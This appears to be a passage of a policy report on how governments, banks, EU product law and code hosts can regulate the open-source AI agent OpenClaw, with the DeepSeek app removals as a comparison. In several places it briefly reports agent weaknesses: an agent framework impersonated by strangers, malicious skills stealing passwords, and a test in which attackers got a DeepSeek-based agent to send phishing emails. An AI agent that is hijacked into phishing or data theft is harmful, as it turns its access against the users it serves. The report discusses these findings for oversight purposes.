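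The subsidies worked against the warnings in one respect, because they encouraged people to use the software before anyone had fixed its main weaknesses. Most of those people were not civil servants. Kendra Schaefer, who researches technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technology extremely fast, but that the adoption of agents was still outpacing them.

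### From OpenClaw to agents in general

It is unclear whether the March notices are still in force in December 2026. The agencies never published them, so there is no reason to expect a published withdrawal. The trust companies' new rules suggest that financial firms, at least, had not relaxed their restrictions by October.

National policy has meanwhile moved towards controlled use. On 8 May three central bodies, including the internet regulator and the industry ministry, issued guidelines for AI agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) summarises. The guidelines identify 19 areas of use, from scientific research to public services. In finance, one of the 19, they encourage agents that help with credit approval, transaction monitoring and account security, according to Shang's *Bank Agents Hold the Line on Risk* (2026).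 Banks reportedly received warnings in March against installing OpenClaw, and the government now wants those same banks to use more agents, provided it can control them.

The guidelines divide an agent's decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. Users keep the final say, and the agent must stay within what they have authorised. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of the policy, adds that the authorities are exploring a registration platform for agents and support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. According to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the guidelines also call for tools to detect and block an agent's non-compliant behaviour.

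Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in the same summary, says that the guidelines mainly address governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, and that legislation will follow. These are largely the organisations that the state could already instruct in March, and they do not include people running OpenClaw at home.

Many of the later measures were voluntary or technical. In June, a national standard gave agents a common identity system, which Cao (2026) compares to identity cards in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. A standards body also published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, aisafetychina interprets the report as a sign of a shift from ad hoc warnings about OpenClaw to more systematic governance.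 In September, the government released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes as a set of principles.

In November, 20 organisations signed a self-discipline pact on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). One signatory, Tencent, has lent OpenClaw full-time maintainers, so it might have some influence on the main code. Two days after the pact, the industry ministry promised tighter control over which agent devices may connect to the network, according to China News Service's *Industry Ministry to Strengthen Network Access Management for Agent Devices* (2026). That should affect phone makers more than people who install free software on a laptop they already own.

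None of this is a general law on agents, and it is some way from an official list of approved domestic versions of OpenClaw. But the identity system could matter more than it seems to, because if Chinese banks and shops began to refuse agents without a registered identity, an unregistered copy of OpenClaw would still run but be much less useful.

China does have binding rules for one kind of agent, and they show that regulation is much easier when there is a vendor. In April the internet regulator issued measures, effective 15 July, on AI services that imitate human personalities for lasting emotional contact. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off custom agents in Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's most popular AI apps, by that date, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The two companies could remove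 the feature from all their users' phones within days. The measures exclude workplace assistants, so they would not cover most uses of OpenClaw, and even if they did, no company could switch it off for everyone.

### Supervisors and banks elsewhere

Hong Kong's government also told its departments not to install OpenClaw, while the Dutch government only advised against using it on sensitive systems. Singapore instead showed organisations how to use the software. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, applies Singapore's governance framework for agents to an OpenClaw deployment. CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published two weeks later by the national cybersecurity agency, recognises the productivity benefits of such agents but calls the risks serious.

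Financial supervisors in other countries have mostly asked questions and given general guidance. In October 2026 three American bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were reportedly asking banks what limits they set for agents and how quickly they could shut one down, but had not issued binding new rules, according to CFi's *Regulators Step Up Efforts to Contain Risks From Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published final guidance the same month. It says companies should specify, based on the risk, when an agent must wait for human approval, according to JRJ's *Global Financial Standard-Setter Calls for Closer Human Oversight of AI Agents* (2026). The Board cannot compel banks to follow the guidance, so its effect depends on national supervisors.

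These approaches are slower than a ban but may last longer. A duty to control every agent that can move money also applies to ZeroClaw and to future forks with new names, which an order naming OpenClaw does not cover.

### Private devices

The March notices did not apply to most people in China. An employee of a small private company could install OpenClaw on an office computer unless the company objected, and anyone outside the affected groups could run it at home. Even a bank employee under the strictest version that Bloomberg described could apparently use it on a personal laptop away from the bank's network. The notices also did not make the software safer for those who kept it, because they required nothing of its developers.

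Banks have some control over private agents because many of them eventually try to log in to the banks' systems. In October, several large American institutions blocked a third-party agent from connecting to theirs. Cai and Zhang (2026) suggest in *What Are Bank of America and Citi Guarding Against?* that banks' next problem is how to serve customers who have their own agents.

In China, an alliance of financial technology firms and 15 other institutions, including several of the largest state banks, took a similar position at the end of October. Under their joint initiative, nobody may use software to read the screen of a financial app, simulate clicks in it or operate it automatically without the financial institution's explicit authorisation, as Yicai's *Beijing FinTech Industry Alliance and 15 Institutions Launch Joint Initiative* (2026) reported. The initiative is not law, and an agent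 that imitates a human user well may be hard to detect. It does cover hobbyists at home, whom the March notices did not, but only when their agents use financial apps, so it would not stop an agent from deleting family photographs.

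## Making someone responsible: EU product law

The Dutch warning and the Chinese notices concerned people who use OpenClaw, and neither required its developers to change anything. Product law instead gives duties to whoever supplies the software. The EU's main law on the security of software products is the Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network, so OpenClaw is the kind of product it covers. It is harder to say whether anybody has duties for OpenClaw. Under the Act, free software can have a manufacturer with full duties, an open-source software steward with light ones, or nobody with any duties.

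### Manufacturer, steward or nobody

The Act applies when someone supplies a product on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Giving software away does not in itself exempt the supplier, since a company may give away an app to sell things through it. The first commercial supply of a product on the EU market is called "placing on the market" and triggers the manufacturer's duties. A manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark.

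On 27 July 2026 the European Commission approved guidance on how to apply these definitions. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow it. Formal adoption still had to wait for all the language versions, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. A March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (European Commission, 2026), contains worked examples that are useful for a case like OpenClaw, though the July wording may differ.

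According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises the July version, free software is the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. People who only contribute code have no duties, however much they contribute.

If somebody does control the software, an authority has to decide whether that person supplies it commercially. Charging a price is the clearest sign. Many companies offer a paid edition alongside a nearly identical free one, and the guidance treats these as separate products and considers only the paid one to be on the market. Free software can also be commercial if its publisher uses it to sell something else or makes users hand over personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. The March draft gives the example of a free fitness app that people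 can use only if they accept targeted advertising. Selling optional training or technical help does not make free software commercial.

Donations are harder to classify. Recital 15 of the Act lists donations that exceed a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but adds that accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial. Orrick reports that, under the July guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if the money exceeds the costs, unless donations work like a price in practice. The draft's example of such a price is a publisher who gives security updates only to donors.

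Software that passes all these tests is not on the market, but it may still have a steward. A steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, and not a private individual. It systematically supports particular free software intended for commercial activities and keeps that software viable.

### Five cases

No authority appears to have classified OpenClaw or anything built on it. The classifications in the table are unofficial and are based on applying the Act and the guidance to what is publicly known.

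| Case | Likely status (unofficial) | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw as Steinberger's own project, until July 2026 | Nobody has duties | A paid edition, or updates reserved for donors |
| OpenClaw under the foundation | The foundation is a steward | Proof that a company controls the project and earns money through it |
| Microsoft Scout | Microsoft is the manufacturer of whatever it sells for customers to install | A service that runs only on Microsoft's servers |
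| Nvidia's NemoClaw | Nvidia is a steward if it gives the software away under an open licence | A price, or a broad reading of "monetise" |
| An anonymous free fork | Nobody has duties | A price, or a company behind it |

Steinberger's months alone closely match one of the draft's examples, in which an individual developer publishes free software under his own name and accepts voluntary donations from companies that use it. The developer has no obligations. OpenAI's sponsorship makes no difference, because under recital 18 the way in which someone financed the development is irrelevant. OpenClaw does handle a great deal of personal data, but it does so on the user's machine and through the user's chosen model provider, and there is no sign that Steinberger demanded the data for himself. All 470 of the security advisories from early 2026 therefore concerned software for which, on this reading,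 nobody owed anything under the Act. (Its first duties had not started by then in any case.)

The foundation is a legal person, so the steward rules may apply. Under Recital 18, a nonprofit's free software does not count as placed on the market as long as all its earnings after costs serve nonprofit aims. The draft applies this even to a browser that earns money from search engines. The foundation's American charity status suggests that it meets this condition, although an authority might want to read its statutes. Open Source For You, a trade magazine, also lists sponsorship and public funding as income that does not make a project commercial.

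The remaining condition is that the software is intended for commercial activities. Under Recital 19, this includes a component that manufacturers build into their products and regularly help develop. Microsoft builds Scout on OpenClaw's code and contributes to that code, so the condition seems easy to meet.

The foundation has called itself a steward, but not in this legal sense. In its launch post, OpenClaw wrote that projects like Linux and Mozilla last because "a neutral steward stands behind them", and that the foundation was taking on the same role. The post does not mention the Cyber Resilience Act, and open-source projects have used the word for years, so its use here is little evidence of the foundation's legal status. That status depends on what the foundation does, whether or not it claims the status.

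Steinberger's job at OpenAI could change this classification, because he still makes the project's technical decisions and OpenAI sells the ChatGPT subscriptions that many people connect to OpenClaw. An authority could argue that OpenAI has primary control of the software and uses it as a platform for selling its own service, which is one of the signs of commercial activity in recital 15. The argument looks weak for now because the foundation publishes the software, OpenClaw works with competitors' models, and OpenAI has promised to keep the project independent. It would be stronger if future releases steered users towards OpenAI's models.

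If customers pay for Microsoft Scout and install it, Microsoft is its manufacturer. Software that people only use remotely is usually outside the Act, according to the law firms Orrick and Addleshaw Goddard (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Cloud services come under a separate directive on network security. If Scout had an installed part that could not do its job without Microsoft's servers, the server software it relies on would count as part of the product.

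NemoClaw is the least certain of the five. With one command, it installs OpenClaw, Nvidia's open-weight models and a secure environment to run them in. Nvidia makes its money from chips, and free software that needs fast chips helps sell them. But the draft's examples of monetisation involve purchases through the software itself, such as a free VPN app that offers extra servers for a fee. The draft's closest example to NemoClaw is a company that sells an operating system and gives its users free code libraries. The draft treats that company as the libraries' steward.

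The anonymous fork has no manufacturer or steward as long as it is free and no organisation supports it. Its code host has no duties for it because, under recital 20, merely hosting software on an open repository does not put it on the market. If the owner started charging for it, they would legally become a manufacturer, but an authority would still need their name and address.

### What a steward has to do

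Article 24 gives stewards three duties. OpenSSF's *The CRA Stewards One Pager*, from an industry group that works on open-source security, reproduces the text:

- write down a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities
- cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product law, when they ask, and give them the policy in a language they can easily understand
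- report certain vulnerabilities and incidents.

None of these duties requires the foundation to make the software secure. A market surveillance authority could ask the foundation how it plans to deal with OpenClaw's lack of a single policy on whom to trust, and expect a proper answer, but it could not use Article 24 to insist on a redesign. A manufacturer whose product had the same weakness would have to fix it or stop selling the product.

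A steward's reporting duties depend on the help it gives. Under the draft guidance, a foundation that only looks after a project's brand and collects donations has nothing to report. If it also runs the servers used to develop the software, it must report severe security incidents that affect those servers. A foundation that employs engineers must also report any vulnerability that it knows attackers are exploiting, and OpenClaw's foundation employs six. It is less clear whether the foundation would have to report a break-in at GitHub, because the duty to report incidents covers systems that the steward itself provides, and OpenClaw is developed on GitHub's.

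According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, the reporting deadlines run from when the organisation is reasonably certain of the problem. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of that point and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. Reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national incident response team, through a single website that was due to be ready by 11 September 2026.

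Manufacturers have had to report since that day, even on products that were already on the market. It is uncertain whether stewards have had to as well, because Recital 126 brings forward "the reporting obligations" without specifying whose. In its *FAQ item index*, the compliance firm Sorena reads this as including stewards, while OpenSSF calls 11 September the deadline for manufacturers but urges stewards to prepare before it. A cautious foundation would already be reporting. The other steward duties start on 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act.

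Manufacturers and stewards may also have to tell users about a problem. A company like Microsoft can email its customers, but the OpenClaw foundation has no list of the people who run its software. It would have to publish a general announcement and hope that they see it.

A manufacturer that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stewards cannot be fined for any infringement, and under recital 120, member states should not impose other financial penalties on them. Under Article 52, an authority can require a steward to correct a breach of its duties, but it cannot back this up with a financial penalty.

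That matters more when the steward is in another country. The definition doesn't require a steward to have an office in the EU, so the Act probably covers an American nonprofit whose software Europeans use commercially. If the nonprofit has no staff or property in the EU and ignores the authority's letters, the authority can do little to it directly. OpenClaw's foundation has good reasons to answer anyway, since it depends on donors and on large companies that do business in Europe.

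### Companies that build on free code

The Act may improve code most effectively through those companies. Under recital 34, a manufacturer that puts someone else's component into its product must check the component first, even if it is free software that was never on the market. The checks can include looking at the component's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases and running extra tests, and they should be stricter for riskier components. An agent framework that can read files and run commands is among the riskiest, and the databases list many vulnerabilities in OpenClaw.

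After the sale, the manufacturer must still deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, throughout a support period. Orrick puts that period at five years or more, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in a free component, it must tell the maintainers, fix the flaw in its own product and, where applicable, share the fix with them. For example, if Microsoft, as Scout's manufacturer, finds a flaw in OpenClaw that lets a stranger pose as a trusted sender, it must tell the OpenClaw project, and OpenClaw users who don't use Scout may get the fix in the next update.

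This has limits. The maintainers don't have to accept the fix, and owners of forks may never see it. A manufacturer can also solve a problem by building a protective layer around OpenClaw without changing its code. And the manufacturer does not become responsible for making the free version comply with the Act.

Frequent changes make these duties heavier for agents than for most software. An update that changes a product's purpose or adds risks the manufacturer had not assessed can count as a substantial modification, and the law then treats the result as a new product that needs a new assessment. In the draft's example, an app that organises people's emails and documents becomes a new product when an update lets it profile its users and decide without them which content to show or suppress. Commercial agents often gain such powers, but a manufacturer can avoid a new assessment if its original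 one covered the new features. A user who adds a skill to a private copy of OpenClaw has no such duties, because the user is not supplying the changed copy to anyone.

Some of the companies are European. OpenClaw's launch post names Siemens (Germany) and Dassault Systèmes (France) among those building AI engineers on NemoClaw for tasks such as checking chip designs. If either sold customers an installable product containing OpenClaw's code, an EU authority would have a manufacturer based in the EU to hold responsible. If the company only used the agent in its own offices, it would not be placing anything on the market.

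The duty to check components starts on 11 December 2027 with the other main duties. Products already on the market by then are exempt from most of these duties unless someone substantially modifies them later. Until that date, the duty to report is the only part of the Act that a company like Microsoft has to follow for an existing product.

### Who provides a self-assembled agent?

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines different roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service can include building it for one's own use. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a purely personal, non-professional activity.

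OpenClaw fits these roles badly because it comes without a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Act help desk describes an agent as a general-purpose model plus some kind of interface, which together make up an AI system. If a dentist downloads OpenClaw, connects it to a ChatGPT subscription and lets it answer patients' emails, one could say that the foundation published a component and the dentist built the system, which would make the dentist both provider and deployer. One could also say that the foundation supplied a finished assistant and the dentist only connected it to a model. The second reading seems closer to how people use the software, but no authority appears to have decided the point.

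Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve practices the Act prohibits, or have transparency duties under Article 50. Most of the Act's demanding requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so the exemption removes few obligations.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. General-purpose agents are hard to classify because they have no single intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material suggests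 that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. OpenClaw's MIT licence allows any use. Read literally, the draft guidelines could make a general assistant high-risk, and it would then lose the open-source exemption. An authority would still have to show that somebody had placed OpenClaw on the market or put it into service. Under the AI Act, making something available on the market also requires a commercial activity.

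Under Article 25, if a school sets up OpenClaw to grade pupils, and this turns it into a high-risk system, the school becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026, the original provider must then help by supplying technical documents, explaining known weaknesses and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The article also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what help they will give, but exempts those who publish tools under a free licence. Few schools could do a provider's work with so little help, so a careful school would not use OpenClaw for grading.

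Article 50 is more relevant to ordinary users. It requires the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people to design the system so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The Dutch government applied the rule to assistants like OpenClaw in its answers to parliament of 29 April, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026). Aerdts wrote that if an assistant can send emails or post comments on its own, its provider must make clear that people are in contact with an AI. The answers do not identify the provider when a user has put the assistant together from free parts. If the provider is the foundation, it could make OpenClaw end every email with a notice, but the code is open, so any user could delete the notice.

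Aerdts described two other ways the AI Act covers autonomous assistants. Assistants used in high-risk areas must meet the Act's strict requirements, including human oversight and a way to stop the system, and companies behind the most capable models must assess and reduce those models' risks. Aerdts also mentioned the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to reduce the risks from bots and fake accounts. That duty has the advantage of applying to the platform regardless of who made the bot.

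The June 2026 amendments also postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026. For now, that duty is therefore the main rule in the AI Act that could affect the dentist's agent, but it is unclear who is responsible for complying with it.

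In *Regulating AI Agents*, which first appeared in March, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits agents poorly in general. They say its drafters assumed that an AI system has clear limits at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that regulators can divide responsibility neatly between the companies involved. Agents break all three assumptions because their risks depend on the tools and accounts they get later. The researchers also doubt that the Act's accuracy requirement makes sense for many of an agent's tasks. If an agent distributes scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, there may be no correct answer to measure it against.

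The criticism is persuasive, though the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously, which allows for some change. Gardhouse and colleagues mostly consider high-risk agents that run on the most capable models, because the Act imposes the most duties there. An OpenClaw agent that sorts a family's email will often fall outside the high-risk rules, so the Act fits it less well.

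### Exempting volunteers

There is a good case for exempting volunteers. If Steinberger had needed a risk assessment, a formal declaration of conformity and a five-year support plan before sharing a weekend project, he would probably have kept it to himself. So would many people whose free code makes other software safer. Heavy duties could also drive unpaid maintainers to abandon existing projects. It seems fairer to place these duties on companies that earn money from the code and can afford to check it.

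This reasoning works well for components. A free library that draws buttons on a screen mostly reaches the public inside other companies' products, and each of those companies has to check it. OpenClaw is different because many people install it directly. When they do, no manufacturer carries out the checks that were supposed to make the exemption safe before the code gets access to their email. The size of this gap is unknown because nobody knows how many people use the free version instead of products like Scout.

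Lawmakers could try to close the gap by imposing full duties on any free project above a certain size. But somebody would have to measure the size, and OpenClaw grew so fast that one person could not have built a compliance department in time. Under recital 13, a member state cannot add its own security requirements for selling products that the Act covers, but it can set stricter rules for the software its own offices buy or use, much as the Chinese state did in March.

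Paying for security may work better than demanding it. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes, in which a free software project can show that it meets some or all of the security requirements. Under recital 21, a manufacturer, a user or a public administration may start or finance the process instead of the developers, so a Dutch ministry worried about OpenClaw could pay for the assessment. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) reports that a group of open-source organisations argued in April 2026 that attestations would bring projects long-term funding and make manufacturers' checks easier. The organisations have an interest in the funding, but they are probably right that a single shared assessment costs less than having every manufacturer repeat the work.

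The European Commission has called attestation a priority and plans an Open Source Maintenance Instrument in the EU's next long-term budget, according to an expert group record it published. Such funding could pay for the redesign that no authority can order a steward to carry out, if the maintainers want it. It would help less against careless forks, because an anonymous developer could copy the improved code on the day of its release and remove the safeguards.

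## Removal from app stores and code hosts: DeepSeek, 2025

An authority that has no power over a program's developer can try to make the program harder to get. Most people install software from a few app stores and code-sharing sites, and the companies that run them can remove a program within hours. In 2025, the chatbot app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disappeared from app stores in two countries after data protection authorities intervened, and a German authority tried to get it removed in Germany.

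DeepSeek was an easier target than OpenClaw because the company made the app, ran its servers and collected the users' data. The authorities therefore knew whom to write to, but their results still differed widely.

### Italy and South Korea

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, sent DeepSeek questions about its use of personal data on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian stores. On 30 January the Garante prohibited the company from processing the data of people in Italy. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante, 2025) bases the order on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban processing.

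The order was addressed to DeepSeek and required no action from Apple or Google. When the Garante checked that day, the app was already gone from both stores. But DeepSeek's website still worked, and people who had already registered could still log in. Although the order covered them too, the Garante had no way to switch off a server in China. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators around the world responded to the company, reports that the ban was still in force a year later.

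South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) achieved more without a ban. DeepSeek admitted to the PIPC on 31 January that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched. It agreed to suspend downloads at the PIPC's recommendation, and the app left the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on the evening of 15 February (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). The suspension affected only new downloads. The PIPC advised existing users not to enter personal data, according to The Asia Business Daily.

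DeepSeek fixed many of the problems over the following weeks. It appointed a local representative, published a privacy policy in Korean, introduced age checks and let users keep their prompts out of AI training. On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a Chinese cloud company.

On 24 April the PIPC published its findings under the country's Personal Information Protection Act, with a list of recommendations. Recommendations that a company accepts within ten days count as an official correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The app returned on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after its removal. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that it accepted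 only some of them.

Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's cooperation partly to the reputation of the PIPC, which had earlier ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also suggest that South Korea may have mattered more to the company commercially than any single European country. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison covers too few countries to separate them. The type of demand may also matter. In May 2025 the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, a small and specific task, and the company did so within a week.

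### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for such transfers, or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these.

On 27 June, Kamp instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Kamp cited Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards when personal data leave the EU for a country whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. Berlin had coordinated the report with three other German state authorities.

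Under Article 16 of the DSA, anyone can report content to a hosting service, which then has to decide what to do about it. The service can disagree with a notice, but ignoring a well-founded one is risky, because the DSA protects hosts from liability for illegal content only while they do not know about it, or if they act promptly once they do. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

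Apple and Google refused to block the DeepSeek app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025* announces a complaint to the two companies under Article 20 of the DSA, which requires large platforms to reconsider such decisions. If that failed, the office could go to an out-of-court settlement body under Article 21, which cannot impose a binding solution.

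The stores had a reasonable legal argument for refusing. Under the European data protection authorities' own guidelines, the rules on transfers do not apply when a company outside the EU collects data directly from users, as DeepSeek does. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, therefore considers Berlin's claim weak, although he thinks DeepSeek may have broken other parts of the GDPR. The Garante had relied on some of those, including the duty to keep data secure.

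Christakis also objects to the procedure. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his view that a notice makes Apple and Google the judges of a complicated privacy dispute, and that the same app could end up illegal in one member state and acceptable in another. He would use a formal order under Article 9 of the DSA, and only against companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate. Such an order is binding, and a court can review it. (Article 9 does not itself create a power to order removal. The authority needs that power under some other law.)

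Notices work much better when the illegality is easy to see. REspect!, a German organisation that reports suspected crimes in online posts, is a "trusted flagger", which means that platforms must deal with its notices first. Platforms deleted or blocked 1,268 (80%) of the 1,576 items it reported in 2025, according to its *TF Bericht 2025* (2026). A moderator can assess a threat in a Facebook post in a minute, but assessing Kamp's notice required a view on Chinese surveillance law.

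The Russmedia judgment of the EU's Court of Justice may give authorities more leverage. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* argues that people can now get around the DSA's protections for hosts by basing their complaints on the GDPR. But the judgment concerned personal data in an advertisement on an online marketplace, and it probably would not make an app store responsible for data that an app collects later.

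### The models stayed available

DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025, but its share of Western markets stayed low. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation held the company back in the West but not elsewhere. The global figure is little evidence of how well the Italian or Korean measures worked, because they were not meant to affect users in Russia or Africa. Western users also had reasons other than regulation to choose ChatGPT.

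None of the three measures affected DeepSeek's models. The company had released them under the same MIT licence that OpenClaw uses, so an Italian who could no longer get the app could still download a model and run it at home. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, notes that running a model locally solves the privacy problem because no data go to China. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, returned more than 1,000 derivative models.

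Downloading a model doesn't remove its security problems, and some of them are worse for agents than for chatbots. In 2025, a US government institute tested DeepSeek's models on the institute's own machines. In simulations, attackers got an agent running on DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of tests, compared with none for OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both, but the old DeepSeek models are still available to anyone who wants to connect one to OpenClaw.

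### What would be illegal about OpenClaw?

Before an authority asks GitHub to remove OpenClaw, it has to say which law the code breaks, and code that someone gives away is not illegal merely because it is insecure. Kamp could point to what DeepSeek did with users' data, but OpenClaw's maintainers do not receive users' data and probably have very few obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act.

EU product law contains a stronger power. Under the 2019 regulation on market surveillance, an authority can require a website to remove content about a dangerous product or show a warning, if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. If the website refuses, the authority can have access to the website restricted. But this power covers products on the market, so it probably excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially. An authority could use it more easily against a paid fork than against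 the original.

If an authority found a legal basis, the effect would depend on the intermediary. The times in the table are estimates based on how the services work.

| Intermediary | What an order could remove | How it could return | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The main repository, with its bug reports and proposed changes | Somebody uploads an existing copy to another site | The code within hours, an organised project within weeks |
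| npm | The package that one command installs | Users install from the source code, or somebody publishes the package under a new name | Hours |
| ClawHub | One skill, or the whole registry | The author uploads the skill again or shares the files directly | Minutes for a skill, days or weeks for a registry |
| Cloud hosts | The ready-made installation | The customer installs OpenClaw on an empty rented server | An hour or so for someone with experience |
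| Phone app stores | A companion app in one country | Users give orders through a chat service or a web page | At once |
| Messaging services | The agent's account | The user opens another account or changes service | Minutes |

GitHub does not automatically disable forks when it disables the original repository, so an order would have to name the forks or cover them all. The project could move to any of OpenClaw's thousands of forks, but users would have to find out which one the maintainers had chosen, and a criminal could easily offer a false one in the meantime.

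Removing the package from npm, which GitHub owns, would block people who cannot install software any other way. It would also cut off updates for many existing users and could break other software that relies on the package. In March 2016 a developer withdrew an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, and thousands of projects stopped building until npm restored it about two hours later. A milder measure would be a warning during installation, which npm can already display.

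Cloud hosts could do more than the table suggests because the agents run on their machines. A host could shut down every server created from its OpenClaw template, which would immediately stop the agents running there. Users might lose stored files and conversations, so it would be fairer to give them notice first, or to shut down only the servers with a dangerous flaw.

Phone apps and chat accounts are the least promising targets. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes phones and other devices as optional attachments to the gateway, which also accepts commands through chat services and a web page. Telegram can cancel an agent account's access key, but the owner can request a new one in a few minutes. Removing the DeepSeek app was more effective because most people used DeepSeek through the app or the website and had no reason to look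 for anything else.

### youtube-dl on GitHub, 2020

GitHub has already removed youtube-dl, a popular free program that downloads videos from YouTube and many other sites, under legal pressure and then put it back. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, demanded that GitHub remove the project and more than a dozen forks. The association cited an American law against tools that get around copy protection, and noted that the program's tests used songs by well-known artists.

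GitHub complied the same day. Users responded by uploading new copies, many to GitHub itself, and the removal made people who had never used youtube-dl want a copy. One user exploited a quirk in how GitHub stores forks to make the code appear inside GitHub's public archive of takedown demands.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then wrote to GitHub on behalf of the maintainers. It argued that youtube-dl does not break any copy protection and plays the same role as a web browser. The maintainers took the songs out of the tests, and GitHub restored the project on 16 November, 24 days after removing it. GitHub promised to have lawyers and technical experts review future claims of this kind and to leave code online when a claim was unclear. It also set aside $1 million to help developers defend themselves.

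The record companies had more success against the project's website. In 2023 a court in Hamburg ruled that a small German hosting company had to take it down. The site went offline that summer, but the code stayed on GitHub. By then many users had moved to yt-dlp, a fork that was developing faster than the original.

A demand to a code host can therefore work within a day, but it mainly removes the place where the project's developers and users meet, rather than the code. This was a nuisance for youtube-dl and would be more serious for OpenClaw, whose users need frequent security updates. At the project's pace before version 2.0, a 24-day gap would span about 11 releases. The maintainers could publish them elsewhere, but the people who most need an update are often those who would not notice the move.

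### Screening skills on ClawHub

Individual skills are a better target than the whole framework. A skill that steals passwords is plainly illegal, so ClawHub's operator can delete it without settling a difficult legal question, and the deletion will affect hardly any lawful users.

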